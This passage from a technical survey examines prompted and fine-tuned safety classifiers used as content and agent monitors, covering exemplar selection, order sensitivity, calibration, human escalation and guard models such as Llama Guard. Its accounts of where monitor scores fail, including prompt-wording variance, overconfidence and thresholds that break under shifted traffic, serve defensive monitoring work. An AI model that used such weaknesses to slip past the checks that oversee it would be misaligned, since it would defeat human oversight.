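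The zero-shot prompt asked whether a video was harmful without defining harm, which in this dataset includes clickbait, gambling and videos of people playing games. A model would be unlikely to guess that a "top 10" title counts as harmful, but exemplars could show it. When Bonagiri and colleagues added definitions of all six kinds of harm to a prompt that already had exemplars, accuracy rose by at most 0.37 percentage points. They didn't test the definitions without exemplars, so definitions alone might have produced part of the 10-point gain.

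Each video's label was the majority vote of crowdworkers, domain experts and a GPT model. Including the GPT model's vote may favour the GPT models in the comparison. The experts agreed with the final labels only 91% of the time.

Results on two other datasets are mixed. With eight exemplars, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on hate speech rose from 77% to 94%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo was already at 92% without any and barely improved. The exemplars seem to have corrected a badly placed boundary between hate speech and other text in GPT-4o-mini, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's boundary needed little correction. On toxic comments, two of the paper's tables contradict each other. One shows exemplars lowering GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from about 75% to 73%, and the other shows them raising it from 71% to 89%.

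Even the best result on the video titles, 79% accuracy on a balanced set, is far below what a filter needs. At that accuracy, the false-alarm and miss rates average about 21%. If both were 21% and 1% of videos were harmful, only about 4% of flagged videos would be harmful.

### Choosing exemplars for each item

An operator can write one fixed set of exemplars or keep a library of labelled items and retrieve the most relevant ones for each new item. The simplest kind of retrieval ranks the library by similarity. One method turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and another, BM25, is a search-engine formula that measures overlap in wording or structure. The method that did best in the YouTube test, BERTScore, works token by token. For each token in the new item, it finds the most similar token in the exemplar, then adds up these best matches:

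similarity(item, exemplar) = Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(item token i, exemplar token j)

Ranking examples by similarity can select near-duplicates. For example, a new title might be "Win free crypto: eat only ice for a week", which combines a scam with a dangerous diet. Here, each half counts as one unit, and the scores are invented.

| Library title | Match on the scam | Match on the diet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
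| "Double your bitcoin tonight" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "Free crypto giveaway, act fast" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "I ate nothing for ten days" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The two most similar titles are both about scams. Selection by coverage scores the set of exemplars as a whole, counting only the set's best match for each part of the item. The program first picks the bitcoin title. Adding the giveaway title would then gain nothing, since the bitcoin title matches both halves of the item at least as well. Adding the fasting title raises the match on the diet from 0.1 to 0.7, so the program picks it next. It continues until the prompt has enough exemplars.

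Bonagiri and colleagues chose exemplars by coverage, and they suggest that eight were enough because a short title has few aspects to cover. The log of an AI agent's work on a computer has many more, so their result may not apply to agent monitors.

Another approach is to choose the items that the model gets wrong. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, start with 16 random exemplars and use them to classify a pool of 500 labelled items. Each item gets a score:

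misconfidence = highest probability of a wrong label / probability of the right label

If the model assigns a harmless post a probability of 0.8 for "yes, hate" and 0.2 for "no", the post scores 4 (0.8/0.2). The eight highest-scoring items then replace half of the original exemplars. On posts from a white supremacist forum, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct (2023) reached an accuracy of 74.2% with random exemplars, 78.2% with the most similar ones, and 87.0% with this mixture.

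Replacing all 16 exemplars with high-scoring items cut accuracy by 12 points, to about the level of random choice. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the loss of the original class proportions, and the drop was indeed under one point on a group of tasks with balanced classes. Anyone who copies the method should also check the labels before adding items to the prompt, because the items that a model gets confidently wrong will include those that an annotator mislabelled.

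A fixed set of examples and a set retrieved for each item fail in different ways. A fixed set biases every verdict through the same prompt, so the operator can measure the bias once and choose a threshold that allows for it. A wrong label in the fixed set affects every verdict and should show up in a test on a few hundred labelled items. However, some items will resemble none of the examples in a fixed set.

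With retrieval, each item gets a different prompt and so, in effect, a different threshold. An item whose nearest neighbours in the library are all labelled harmful is more likely to be flagged, which helps if the neighbours are truly similar to it but hurts if they only share its vocabulary. A wrong label in the library affects only the items that retrieve it, so an average over a test set can easily hide the error. Retrieval also returns examples even when nothing in the library is close. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a minimum similarity for each library item and sends a post to a human if no retrieved item meets its minimum.

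Findings conflict on whether the examples in a prompt should be balanced between classes. Bonagiri and colleagues found that choosing examples by relevance alone usually worked better than forcing equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, with both GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B. But Zhang and colleagues found that retrieval without balancing made Llama-3.1-8B unstable on spam and toxic comments. Only 13% of the messages in their spam library were spam, so unbalanced retrieval would often have produced prompts with hardly any spam examples. The problem also appeared with toxic comments, where the library was evenly split, so the model probably matters too.

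Retrieving similar exemplars isn't always worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues combined spam, toxicity and negative reviews into a single "harmful" class, similar exemplars beat random ones only when the prompt contained few exemplars. Llama's best F1 was 0.918 with 192 random exemplars and 0.863 with 48 retrieved ones. Retrieval also requires far more labelled examples than appear in the prompt. Lu and colleagues used 40,000 labelled posts, and an operator with that many could instead fine-tune a classifier or train a probe.

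### Order against choice

Reordering the same exemplars can change a classifier's verdict. Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* that this happens because each token in most current language models can draw only on the tokens before it. The model processes the first exemplar without information from the others and the last with information from all of them, so moving an exemplar changes how the model represents it.

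In one study, models rated the sentiment of sentences on a five-point scale, with the same ten exemplars in the prompt arranged in 20 different orders. Of the sentences that Llama-2-13B (2023) rated correctly under most orders, it rated 58% incorrectly under at least one. The figure was 7% for Flan-T5-XXL (2022), whose design lets it process each exemplar in the context of all the others. However, Flan-T5-XXL was less accurate overall, so stability under reordering doesn't show that a classifier is good.

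Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared how much accuracy depends on the order of the examples in a prompt and on which examples are chosen. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and arranged each set in the same ten orders. The average standard deviation of accuracy was 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the set changed. The gap was smaller on classification tasks, where the standard deviation was 9% higher for choice than for order. Among the newest models tested, GPT-5-nano (2025) was more sensitive to order (2.3 points against 2.0) and Gemma-3-27B (2025) to choice (2.6 against 1.6).

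Even when accuracy has a standard deviation of only two points, the balance between false alarms and misses can shift much more. None of the tasks concerned safety. The classification tasks used 8 to 28 examples and mostly involved sorting news and encyclopedia texts by topic.

No order of the examples is best for every model. Bonagiri and colleagues found that putting the most similar example next to the item helped the GPT models but not Mistral or Llama, which did better with the examples in the order the program had picked them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest searching for a good order. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 random orders on a labelled development set was enough to get over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and the set needed only about 250 items. But a good order for one set of maths problems was no better than average on another, so a change of policy would probably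 require a new search. A set of 250 items is also too small for choosing an order by its false-alarm rate when that rate has to be very low, because at a rate of 1% even 250 benign items would produce only two or three false alarms.

### New and personal policies

Exemplars are most attractive when a policy is new or applies to only one community. Zhang and colleagues simulated a new category by leaving toxic comments out of the exemplars and then testing on them. Llama-3.1-8B still blocked more than 98% of them if the prompt had enough exemplars of spam and negative reviews. When there were few other exemplars, adding one or two toxic ones helped a lot, and so did a written definition. This is weak evidence about new policies, since the model had surely learned what toxic comments are in training. Getting the model to allow toxic comments is a harder test because it goes against that training.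 Combining a written redefinition with relabelled exemplars worked best on this test. With the redefinition and eight relabelled exemplars among 128 others, the model let through about 99% of toxic comments.

Exemplars can also help a monitor catch altered copies of a reported item. Zhang and colleagues garbled harmful texts to different degrees and added them to the test set. With 196 ordinary exemplars, Llama caught 93% of the most heavily garbled toxic texts, and adding one garbled version of the same text raised this above 99%. But adding four garbled versions of a spam message lowered the catch rate for the most heavily garbled spam to below 90%. These figures cover only the harmful copies, so they don't show how many harmless texts the extra exemplars caused the model to block.

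When a policy changes, old labelled examples can become wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this on posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about conflict between men and women. Moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk, and a revised policy with new exemptions changed the labels of 20% of them. The table shows the percentage of posts that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) classified correctly, averaged over the four levels.

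| Prompt | Old policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 50 | 46 |
| Retrieved exemplars with the old labels | 65 | 54 |

Outdated examples lost about half their advantage but were still better than none, presumably because 80% of the labels hadn't changed. An average doesn't show how the model did on the posts whose labels had changed, which are the ones that matter to whoever revised the policy. Lu and colleagues also built a system that replaces the prompted classifier with a vote among the 16 most similar posts in the library. Once the library had the revised labels, this system was 83% accurate, almost the same as before the change. So the labels in a library can represent a policy very well, provided that someone updates them.

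Guard models can also accept examples in their prompts. Meta's 2023 Llama Guard paper describes adapting the model to a different list of harm categories by putting the new categories and a few examples in the prompt.

An exemplar can also include a reason for its label. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, using Llama-3.1-8B and 48 exemplars.

| Exemplars | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
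|---|---|---|
| From public datasets | 20% | 12% |
| From Mastodon | 22% | 16% |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 2% | 20% |

Labelled examples from the same platform as the test posts did slightly worse than examples from elsewhere, until each came with a reason that another language model had written to fit the label. False alarms then fell by more than 90%, but misses rose. The new format also had Llama, the classifier, write a reason before giving its own label, so the improvement may come partly from reasoning. The false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary traffic, because a similar few-shot classifier had already flagged half of the test posts.

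### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

A model that can work out an answer by reasoning may not need examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples did not improve the reasoning of fairly capable models such as Qwen2.5 (2024) and mainly showed them how to format their output, though weaker and older models did benefit. *From Harm to Help* (2025) finds that worked examples can hurt models trained to reason at length. One example cut accuracy on a mathematics competition by roughly 6% to 16%, and three cut it by up to 35%. On science questions, three examples cut accuracy by 4% to 8%. However, these examples contained long chains of reasoning, so they were very different from a short message with a label.

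Other results are more favourable. Qiu and colleagues tested 2026 models on logic problems with and without eight worked examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Medium, zero-shot | Medium, 8 exemplars | Hard, zero-shot | Hard, 8 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
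| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 82.0 | 87.1 |

The smallest model gained most, while the others gained a few points or lost one or two. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of arithmetic with dates and times, GPT-5-nano scored 0.77 with two exemplars and 0.66 with eight. Missing answers, rather than harm from the extra exemplars, could explain the whole drop. They counted as wrong, and 88 of 500 answers were missing with eight exemplars, compared with 22 with two.

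A model can't derive the choices in a moderation policy, such as whether clickbait counts as harmful, the way it can derive answers in logic and arithmetic. Exemplars should therefore remain more useful for moderation than for mathematics. The 15-point gain that Lu and colleagues found with a 2026 model, before the policy changed, is consistent with this. But there are few direct tests of exemplars in safety monitors built on reasoning models. None of these studies gave a model labelled transcripts of an AI agent's work, where a single exemplar could be thousands of words long.

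## Whether the confidence scores can be trusted

An operator can use a classifier's confidence score to set a threshold or to pick out the verdicts most likely to be wrong. These uses require different properties of the score, so it can be suitable for one and not the other.

### Calibration and how to measure it

If a classifier is calibrated, 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. When it chooses between two label words, its confidence is the probability of the label it chose, so a score of 0.10 for "flag" means a "pass" with 90% confidence.

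The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier judges 100 messages. Its confidence averages 0.95 on 60 of them, and it gets 48 of those right, an accuracy of 0.80. Its confidence averages 0.65 on the other 40, and it gets 24 of those right, an accuracy of 0.60.

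ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a classifier useful. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that labels every message harmless with 99.9% confidence has an ECE of zero but catches none of the harmful ones.

### What one accuracy figure hides

Hu built the Safety-Flag benchmark to measure three properties of a model separately: whether its errors are mostly false alarms or mostly misses, how well calibrated its confidence is, and whether its wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than its right ones.

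The benchmark has about 1,400 items, about 200 from each of seven public datasets, and roughly half are harmful. The datasets include XSTest, Ethics and WildGuard, as well as sets of offensive dialogue and of hateful statements without slurs. The zero-shot prompt asks every model for a verdict, "A" or "B", and a confidence from 1 to 10. Hu calculates a second confidence from the probabilities of the two letters. As a check, two 2026 models relabelled 150 items without seeing the original labels, and both mostly agreed with them.

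The table shows results for six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024. The last two columns give the error rate on all items and on the half with the highest token-probability confidence.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | Errors, all items | Errors, surest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.088 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
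| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.105 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.086 | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.166 | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.040 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.189 | 46.4% | 33.2% |

All six models were overconfident. OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful items, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was about as low as that of Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model, because OLMo was also less confident. Someone choosing a monitor by calibration alone could easily have picked OLMo.

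A single expected calibration error (ECE) can also average over very different calibration on harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on benign ones. It flagged nearly everything with high confidence, so its confidence matched its accuracy only on the harmful items.

For every model, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability, but token probability was better at ranking items by how likely the model was to be wrong. Hu measures ranking by averaging the error rate as the model is given a growing share of the items, from the few it is surest of to all of them, so lower is better. The average was 0.048 with token probabilities and 0.067 with stated confidence for Qwen2.5-32B, and 0.246 and 0.305 for OLMo. Stated confidence likely ranks items worse in part because it uses a scale from 1 to 10, so many items get the same score and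 can't be ordered. Checking how often five sampled answers agreed did worse than token probability for every model, and it took five runs.

Token probabilities are therefore the better choice for an operator who has access to them and some labelled data, because calibration is easy to fix afterwards but ranking isn't.

Reasoning before the verdict doesn't always make the token probability useless as a confidence score. Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B (2025), a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason first. It had a false-alarm rate of 17%, a miss rate of 21% and an accuracy of 81.5%. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with about 0.185 if the chosen letter had always had a probability near 1.

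### Rescaling overconfident scores

The standard repair is temperature scaling, which divides the difference d between the logits of the two label words by a constant T, the temperature:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

A score of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of d = ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6 between the two labels' logits. Dividing by a temperature of 3 reduces the difference to 1.53 and the score to 0.82.

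The operator chooses the T that gives the lowest average penalty on a set of labelled items. The penalty for each item is −ln(probability of the correct label). Suppose 82% of the verdicts with a confidence of 0.99 are right. Each right verdict has a penalty of 0.01 and each wrong one 4.61, for an average of 0.84. Lowering the confidence to 0.82 changes the penalties to 0.20 and 1.71, and the average falls to 0.47.

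Dividing d by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 and no verdict changes. The items also stay in the same order. An operator using a threshold of 0.99 can switch to 0.82 and flag the same items.

Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, for example from 0.198 to 0.035 for Mistral. Llama's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118, but Llama still flagged 85% of benign items. Correcting that would require adjusting for label bias by adding a constant to d, as well as dividing d by the temperature.

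A temperature fitted on a balanced test set gives probabilities that hold only for balanced traffic. Suppose a score of 0.82 means an 82% chance of harm on a set that is half harmful. The odds are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1. If only one item in a thousand is harmful in real use, and the items are otherwise similar, the odds must be multiplied by 1/999, which lowers the chance of harm to about 0.5%.

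The correction can also fail when the content changes. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested seven open-weight models that judge images. They used labelled data from one benchmark to choose a prompt and a correction for each model. The average ECE was 0.042 on new items from the same benchmark and 0.133 on a different one. On the second benchmark, the average false-alarm rate also exceeded the 5% that the thresholds were chosen to maintain.

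The scores are unreliable partly because they change with the wording of the prompt. When Weng and colleagues reworded the prompt in 15 ways without changing the task, the standard deviation of an item's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30. A typical prompt was so overconfident that a constant score of 0.5 would have done better by the same logarithmic penalty. Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts before applying the correction reduced the ECE on the second benchmark to 0.097. Most operators won't want to run a monitor 15 times per item, but averaging three prompts, without any labelled data, typically gave 60% of the improvement from averaging all 15.

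### Sending doubtful items to people

Under abstention, the classifier decides only the items it is most confident about and a person decides the rest. Sending the less confident half to people cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the remaining items from 13.6% to 4.4%. Sending only the least confident fifth cut it to 7.3%. Sending items at random would have left the error rate at 13.6%.

The benefit of human review depends on how reliably a model gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers. OLMo's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, because it made many of its mistakes with high confidence and those would never reach a reviewer. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, since it doesn't change how the items rank by confidence. Reviewing half of the items would also cost far more than most platforms could afford, since even a fifth of a million conversations is 200,000 reviews.

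Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small second model to decide which of a language model's verdicts to escalate. It uses the label-word probabilities, the stated confidence and whether the language model called the case inconclusive to predict whether a verdict is correct. The prompt offers two inconclusive answers, one for missing evidence and one for a gap in the policy, so that policy gaps can go to the people who write the rules. Bachar and colleagues mention no exemplars.

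In one test on text, gpt-4o-mini (2024) made 150 mistakes in about 900 verdicts. A simple rule that escalated verdicts when the two most probable answers were close sent 331 of them to people, while the trained model sent 148. By a rough calculation from the published figures, each caught about 100 of the mistakes.

But the reported savings are much too large. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $38, compared with $127 for trusting every verdict. Their formula counts only the cost of mistakes that get through, so a caught mistake already costs nothing, but it then also subtracts the cost of each caught mistake. Under this formula, a perfect system would have a negative cost. Counting each mistake once gives about $120. The saving is small because they assume that a review costs 64% as much as a mistake, and it would be larger where mistakes are more expensive.

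Results on videos were mixed. For Qwen3-32B (2025), the trained model did no better than the simple rule, and both cost more than trusting every verdict, even under the favourable formula. The method also needed about 3,500 labelled verdicts to train on the text data.

### What a miss costs

Hu combines the two error rates into an average cost per item:

R = (1 − π)·FA + π·λ·Miss

Here π is the base rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. The table applies the formula to three of the models and adds the option of flagging nothing.

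| | π = 50%, λ = 1 | π = 1%, λ = 1 | π = 1%, λ = 10 | π = 1%, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Flag nothing | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Hu finds that OLMo is the cheapest model when at most 5% of content is harmful and misses are no worse than false alarms. But in every case where OLMo is cheaper than Qwen2.5-32B, flagging nothing is cheaper still. To see why, divide the formula by 1 − π and write r for πλ/(1 − π), which gives FA + r·Miss. OLMo costs less than Qwen when r is below 0.19, while flagging nothing costs less than either of them whenever r is below 0.20. A filter with a 10% false-alarm rate is worth having only if misses are common or costly enough to justify it. (On ordinary traffic, false-alarm rates should be lower.)

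The same reasoning gives a threshold for a calibrated score. If an item has a probability p of being harmful, passing it has an expected cost of pλ and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

p > 1 / (1 + λ)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging is a probability of 0.09. This threshold works only if the monitor's probabilities are accurate for the traffic it sees.

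### Several levels of strictness

A score for "harmful" measures the model's confidence that an item breaks a rule, not how severe the harm is. Using one score with two thresholds is therefore a poor way to give children a strict filter and adults a looser one. A mild insult might score 0.99 because it is plainly an insult, while a veiled death threat might score 0.60. Raising the threshold to allow mild insults would let the threat through first.

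Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, tested this with 4,000 items that annotators had sorted into five levels of severity. Under the strict policy, everything above the lowest level counts as harmful. The moderate policy also allows the second level, and the loose policy also allows the third. GPT-5 (2025) got a separate written rubric for each policy. The guard models Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard got a separate threshold for each policy, tuned on labelled data. The table shows F1 on user prompts.

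| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Even with tuned thresholds, Qwen3Guard's F1 fell by 16 points between the strict and loose policies. Llama Guard's F1 under the strict policy was 66.7, the same as flagging every item would achieve.

Some of the fall in F1 comes from the test itself. Half of the items are harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 falls when harmful items are rarer. A classifier with false-alarm and miss rates of 10% under both policies would score 90 under the strict one and 82 under the loose one. This effect can't explain all of Qwen3Guard's fall, or why GPT-5 did best under the moderate policy.

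Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to rate severity from 0 to 100. With fixed thresholds of 20, 40 and 60, it scored 80.6, 83.6 and 76.6. The table shows its scores with tuned thresholds.

A prompted model may also be able to rate severity. To produce FlexGuard's training data, Ding and colleagues asked Doubao-1.6-Pro, a general-purpose model from ByteDance, to score items using a severity rubric. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human severity levels on user prompts and 0.81 on model responses. An operator who needs several levels of strictness should therefore ask for a severity rating instead of reusing the model's confidence, but would still need to test the thresholds on labelled items.

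### When the interface hides the probabilities

Access to token probabilities is becoming rarer. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the large developers offer. Anthropic has never provided token probabilities for Claude. Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI provided them for the 20 most probable tokens in GPT-4.1, for none in GPT-5, and, in some configurations, for only five in GPT-5.4.

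Without these probabilities, an operator can't apply the corrections for label bias or, more importantly, finely control the threshold. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of benign items with its highest stated confidence. Any threshold on stated confidence that still flags anything will then have a false-alarm rate of at least 2%. Running the model 20 times and counting the "flag" answers gives a rough probability, but it takes 20 times the compute and can't distinguish a probability of 1% from one of 0.1%.

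The loss from using stated confidence instead of token probabilities may be smaller with newer models. Hsiao compared the two on a different task, judging the quality of summaries, with prompts that had no exemplars. On the more subjective criteria, the token-based score held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Hu's opposite finding about ranking mistakes comes from older and much smaller models, and neither result shows which signal would better rank a current model's moderation mistakes.

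Instructions can also make stated confidence better calibrated. Hsiao had models check whether claims matched their sources, using a prompt that told them they had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations and asked them to argue for both answers before deciding. Among models from 2026, calibration error fell from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4, from 10.2% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning about overconfidence produced most of the improvement. Older models became about two points less accurate with the new prompt, while the newer ones became slightly more accurate.

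### Calibration with exemplars

Adding examples to the prompt improves accuracy more reliably than it improves calibration. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that one example raised LLaMA-30B's accuracy on film reviews from 61% to 93% but worsened its expected calibration error from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy was 96% and the calibration error was 0.080.

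*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) measured few-shot calibration on safety data with three newer models. The models labeled Wikipedia comments as toxic or not and sorted the WildGuard prompts into 15 classes. Elsewhere in the paper, tests on the same models used 5 to 15 exemplars. The table shows ECE with randomly chosen exemplars.

| Model | Task | Uncorrected | Temperature from exemplars | CalibFormer |
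|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (2025) | Toxic comments | 0.199 | 0.126 | 0.090 |
| | WildGuard | 0.465 | 0.081 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Toxic comments | 0.104 | 0.070 | 0.034 |
| | WildGuard | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-E4B (2026) | Toxic comments | 0.152 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| | WildGuard | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.054 |

The corrections use the exemplars as a tiny test set. The operator can check what the model predicts for the second exemplar after seeing the first, for the third after seeing the first two, and so on. Comparing these predictions with the exemplars' labels shows how overconfident the model is with this particular prompt. The operator can then fit a temperature to these predictions and labels without collecting more labels.

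Dhar and colleagues developed CalibFormer, a very small model that uses the same comparisons to estimate how likely the final verdict is to be right. They trained it on ten classification tasks and three other language models. One of the tasks was detecting toxic chat messages, so the toxicity test wasn't entirely new to it. Both corrections can set a different temperature for each prompt. Unlike a single temperature for the whole system, they can therefore change the order in which items go to reviewers when the exemplars vary from item to item, but they still don't change any verdict.

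Zhang and colleagues found that temperature scaling did little for few-shot prompts. Fitting a separate temperature for each fixed prompt still usually worked best in their tests, which is consistent with the later result. An operator who changes the exemplars will probably need to fit a new temperature.

These safety results all come from small open-weight models. Dhar and colleagues also tested one larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), with five to eight exemplars, but not on safety tasks. Its uncorrected ECE with random exemplars ranged from 0.078 to 0.177. There seem to be no published calibration measurements for any 2026 frontier model classifying harmful content from exemplars.

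Tests on other tasks suggest that frontier models differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence in its answers to research questions but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was much closer to calibrated.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions without exemplars. They used the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than guessing and worse than older Gemini models. Flash-Lite is the kind of cheap, fast model that an operator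 might well choose to screen every message.

The closest few-shot test of frontier models is Kim, Kim and colleagues' (2026) *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, which gave 19 models four labelled portraits and asked them to label 198 others as real or AI-generated, with a confidence from 0 to 100. The models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, and the leading models released in July were better calibrated. The models still erred in different directions. Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of real photographs AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick missed 91% of the portraits made with ChatGPT. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI-generated portrait but wrongly flagged 23% of the real ones.

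Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with five other sets of four exemplars. About a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, though not always because of the exemplars. For GPT-5.5, 11.4% of verdicts differed between two runs with different exemplars, but 9.1% differed between two runs with identical prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 6.8% and 1.5%. An operator can estimate the variation between identical runs without labels by running the same prompt twice on a few hundred items.

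## Comparison with fine-tuned classifiers

A prompted classifier's verdicts change with the prompt's wording, label words and examples because only the prompt defines the task. Fine-tuning puts much of that definition into the model's weights, which makes verdicts cheaper and usually more consistent but makes the policy harder to change.

### What training changes

A fine-tuned classifier can start out as the same language model with the same label words. Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models this way. Each training item was a complete prompt, with criteria and a transcript, followed by the correct answer, "1" or "0". The training program ignores every token except the answer and calculates

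loss = −ln P(correct label word)

Training minimises the same loss as temperature scaling, but adjusts millions of numbers instead of one. Suppose the model scores a harmful transcript at 0.30. The loss is 1.20, and its slope with respect to the difference between the two logits is the score minus the correct answer, 0.30 − 1 = −0.70. Training changes each trainable weight slightly in the direction that widens the difference. A harmful transcript that already scores 0.98 has a slope of only −0.02, so the weights change mostly in response to items the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

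Training also removes constant label bias. Adding the same amount to every logit difference changes the total loss at a rate of

Σ (score − correct answer)

After training, a fine-tuned classifier's average score on its training set is about equal to the share of harmful items in that set. A model that flags nearly everything therefore can't keep doing so if half of its training items are benign. But if only one item in a thousand is harmful in real use, its scores need a base-rate correction, like any others fitted on balanced data.

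Fine-tuning trains a model to use anything that helps predict the label, whether or not it comes from the policy text. If every training item has the same policy in its prompt, the model can learn the rule from the labels and ignore the policy text. The operator can then shorten or drop the prompt, but changing the rule requires new labels and more training.

### Where the policy goes

Some classifiers are trained for one policy. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, scores inputs on a fixed set of categories, and developers can't add their own.

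General guard models cover a broad list of harms, which is often included in the prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first well-known one, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Meta used three quarters of them for training. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first token is the score.

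To make the model use the list of categories, the researchers edited some of the training items. In some cases they removed random categories that an item didn't violate, which left its label unchanged. In others they removed every category it did violate and changed its label to "safe". A request for help buying illegal guns is therefore "unsafe" when the prompt lists weapons and "safe" when it doesn't, so the model can't get both right from the request alone.

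Inan and colleagues then tested Llama Guard on 1,680 prompts labelled under OpenAI's policy. They measured the area under the curve of precision against the share of harmful prompts caught, where 1.0 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four exemplars for each of OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.872, slightly above the 0.856 of OpenAI's own API. Exemplars can help a fine-tuned classifier with an unfamiliar policy, although these gaps are small.

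Another group of models is trained to apply any policy they are given. OpenAI trained its Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching experts' verdicts under a written policy, and used the same approach for gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares both with general-purpose models from 2025. It does not mention few-shot examples. The table gives percentages.

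| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
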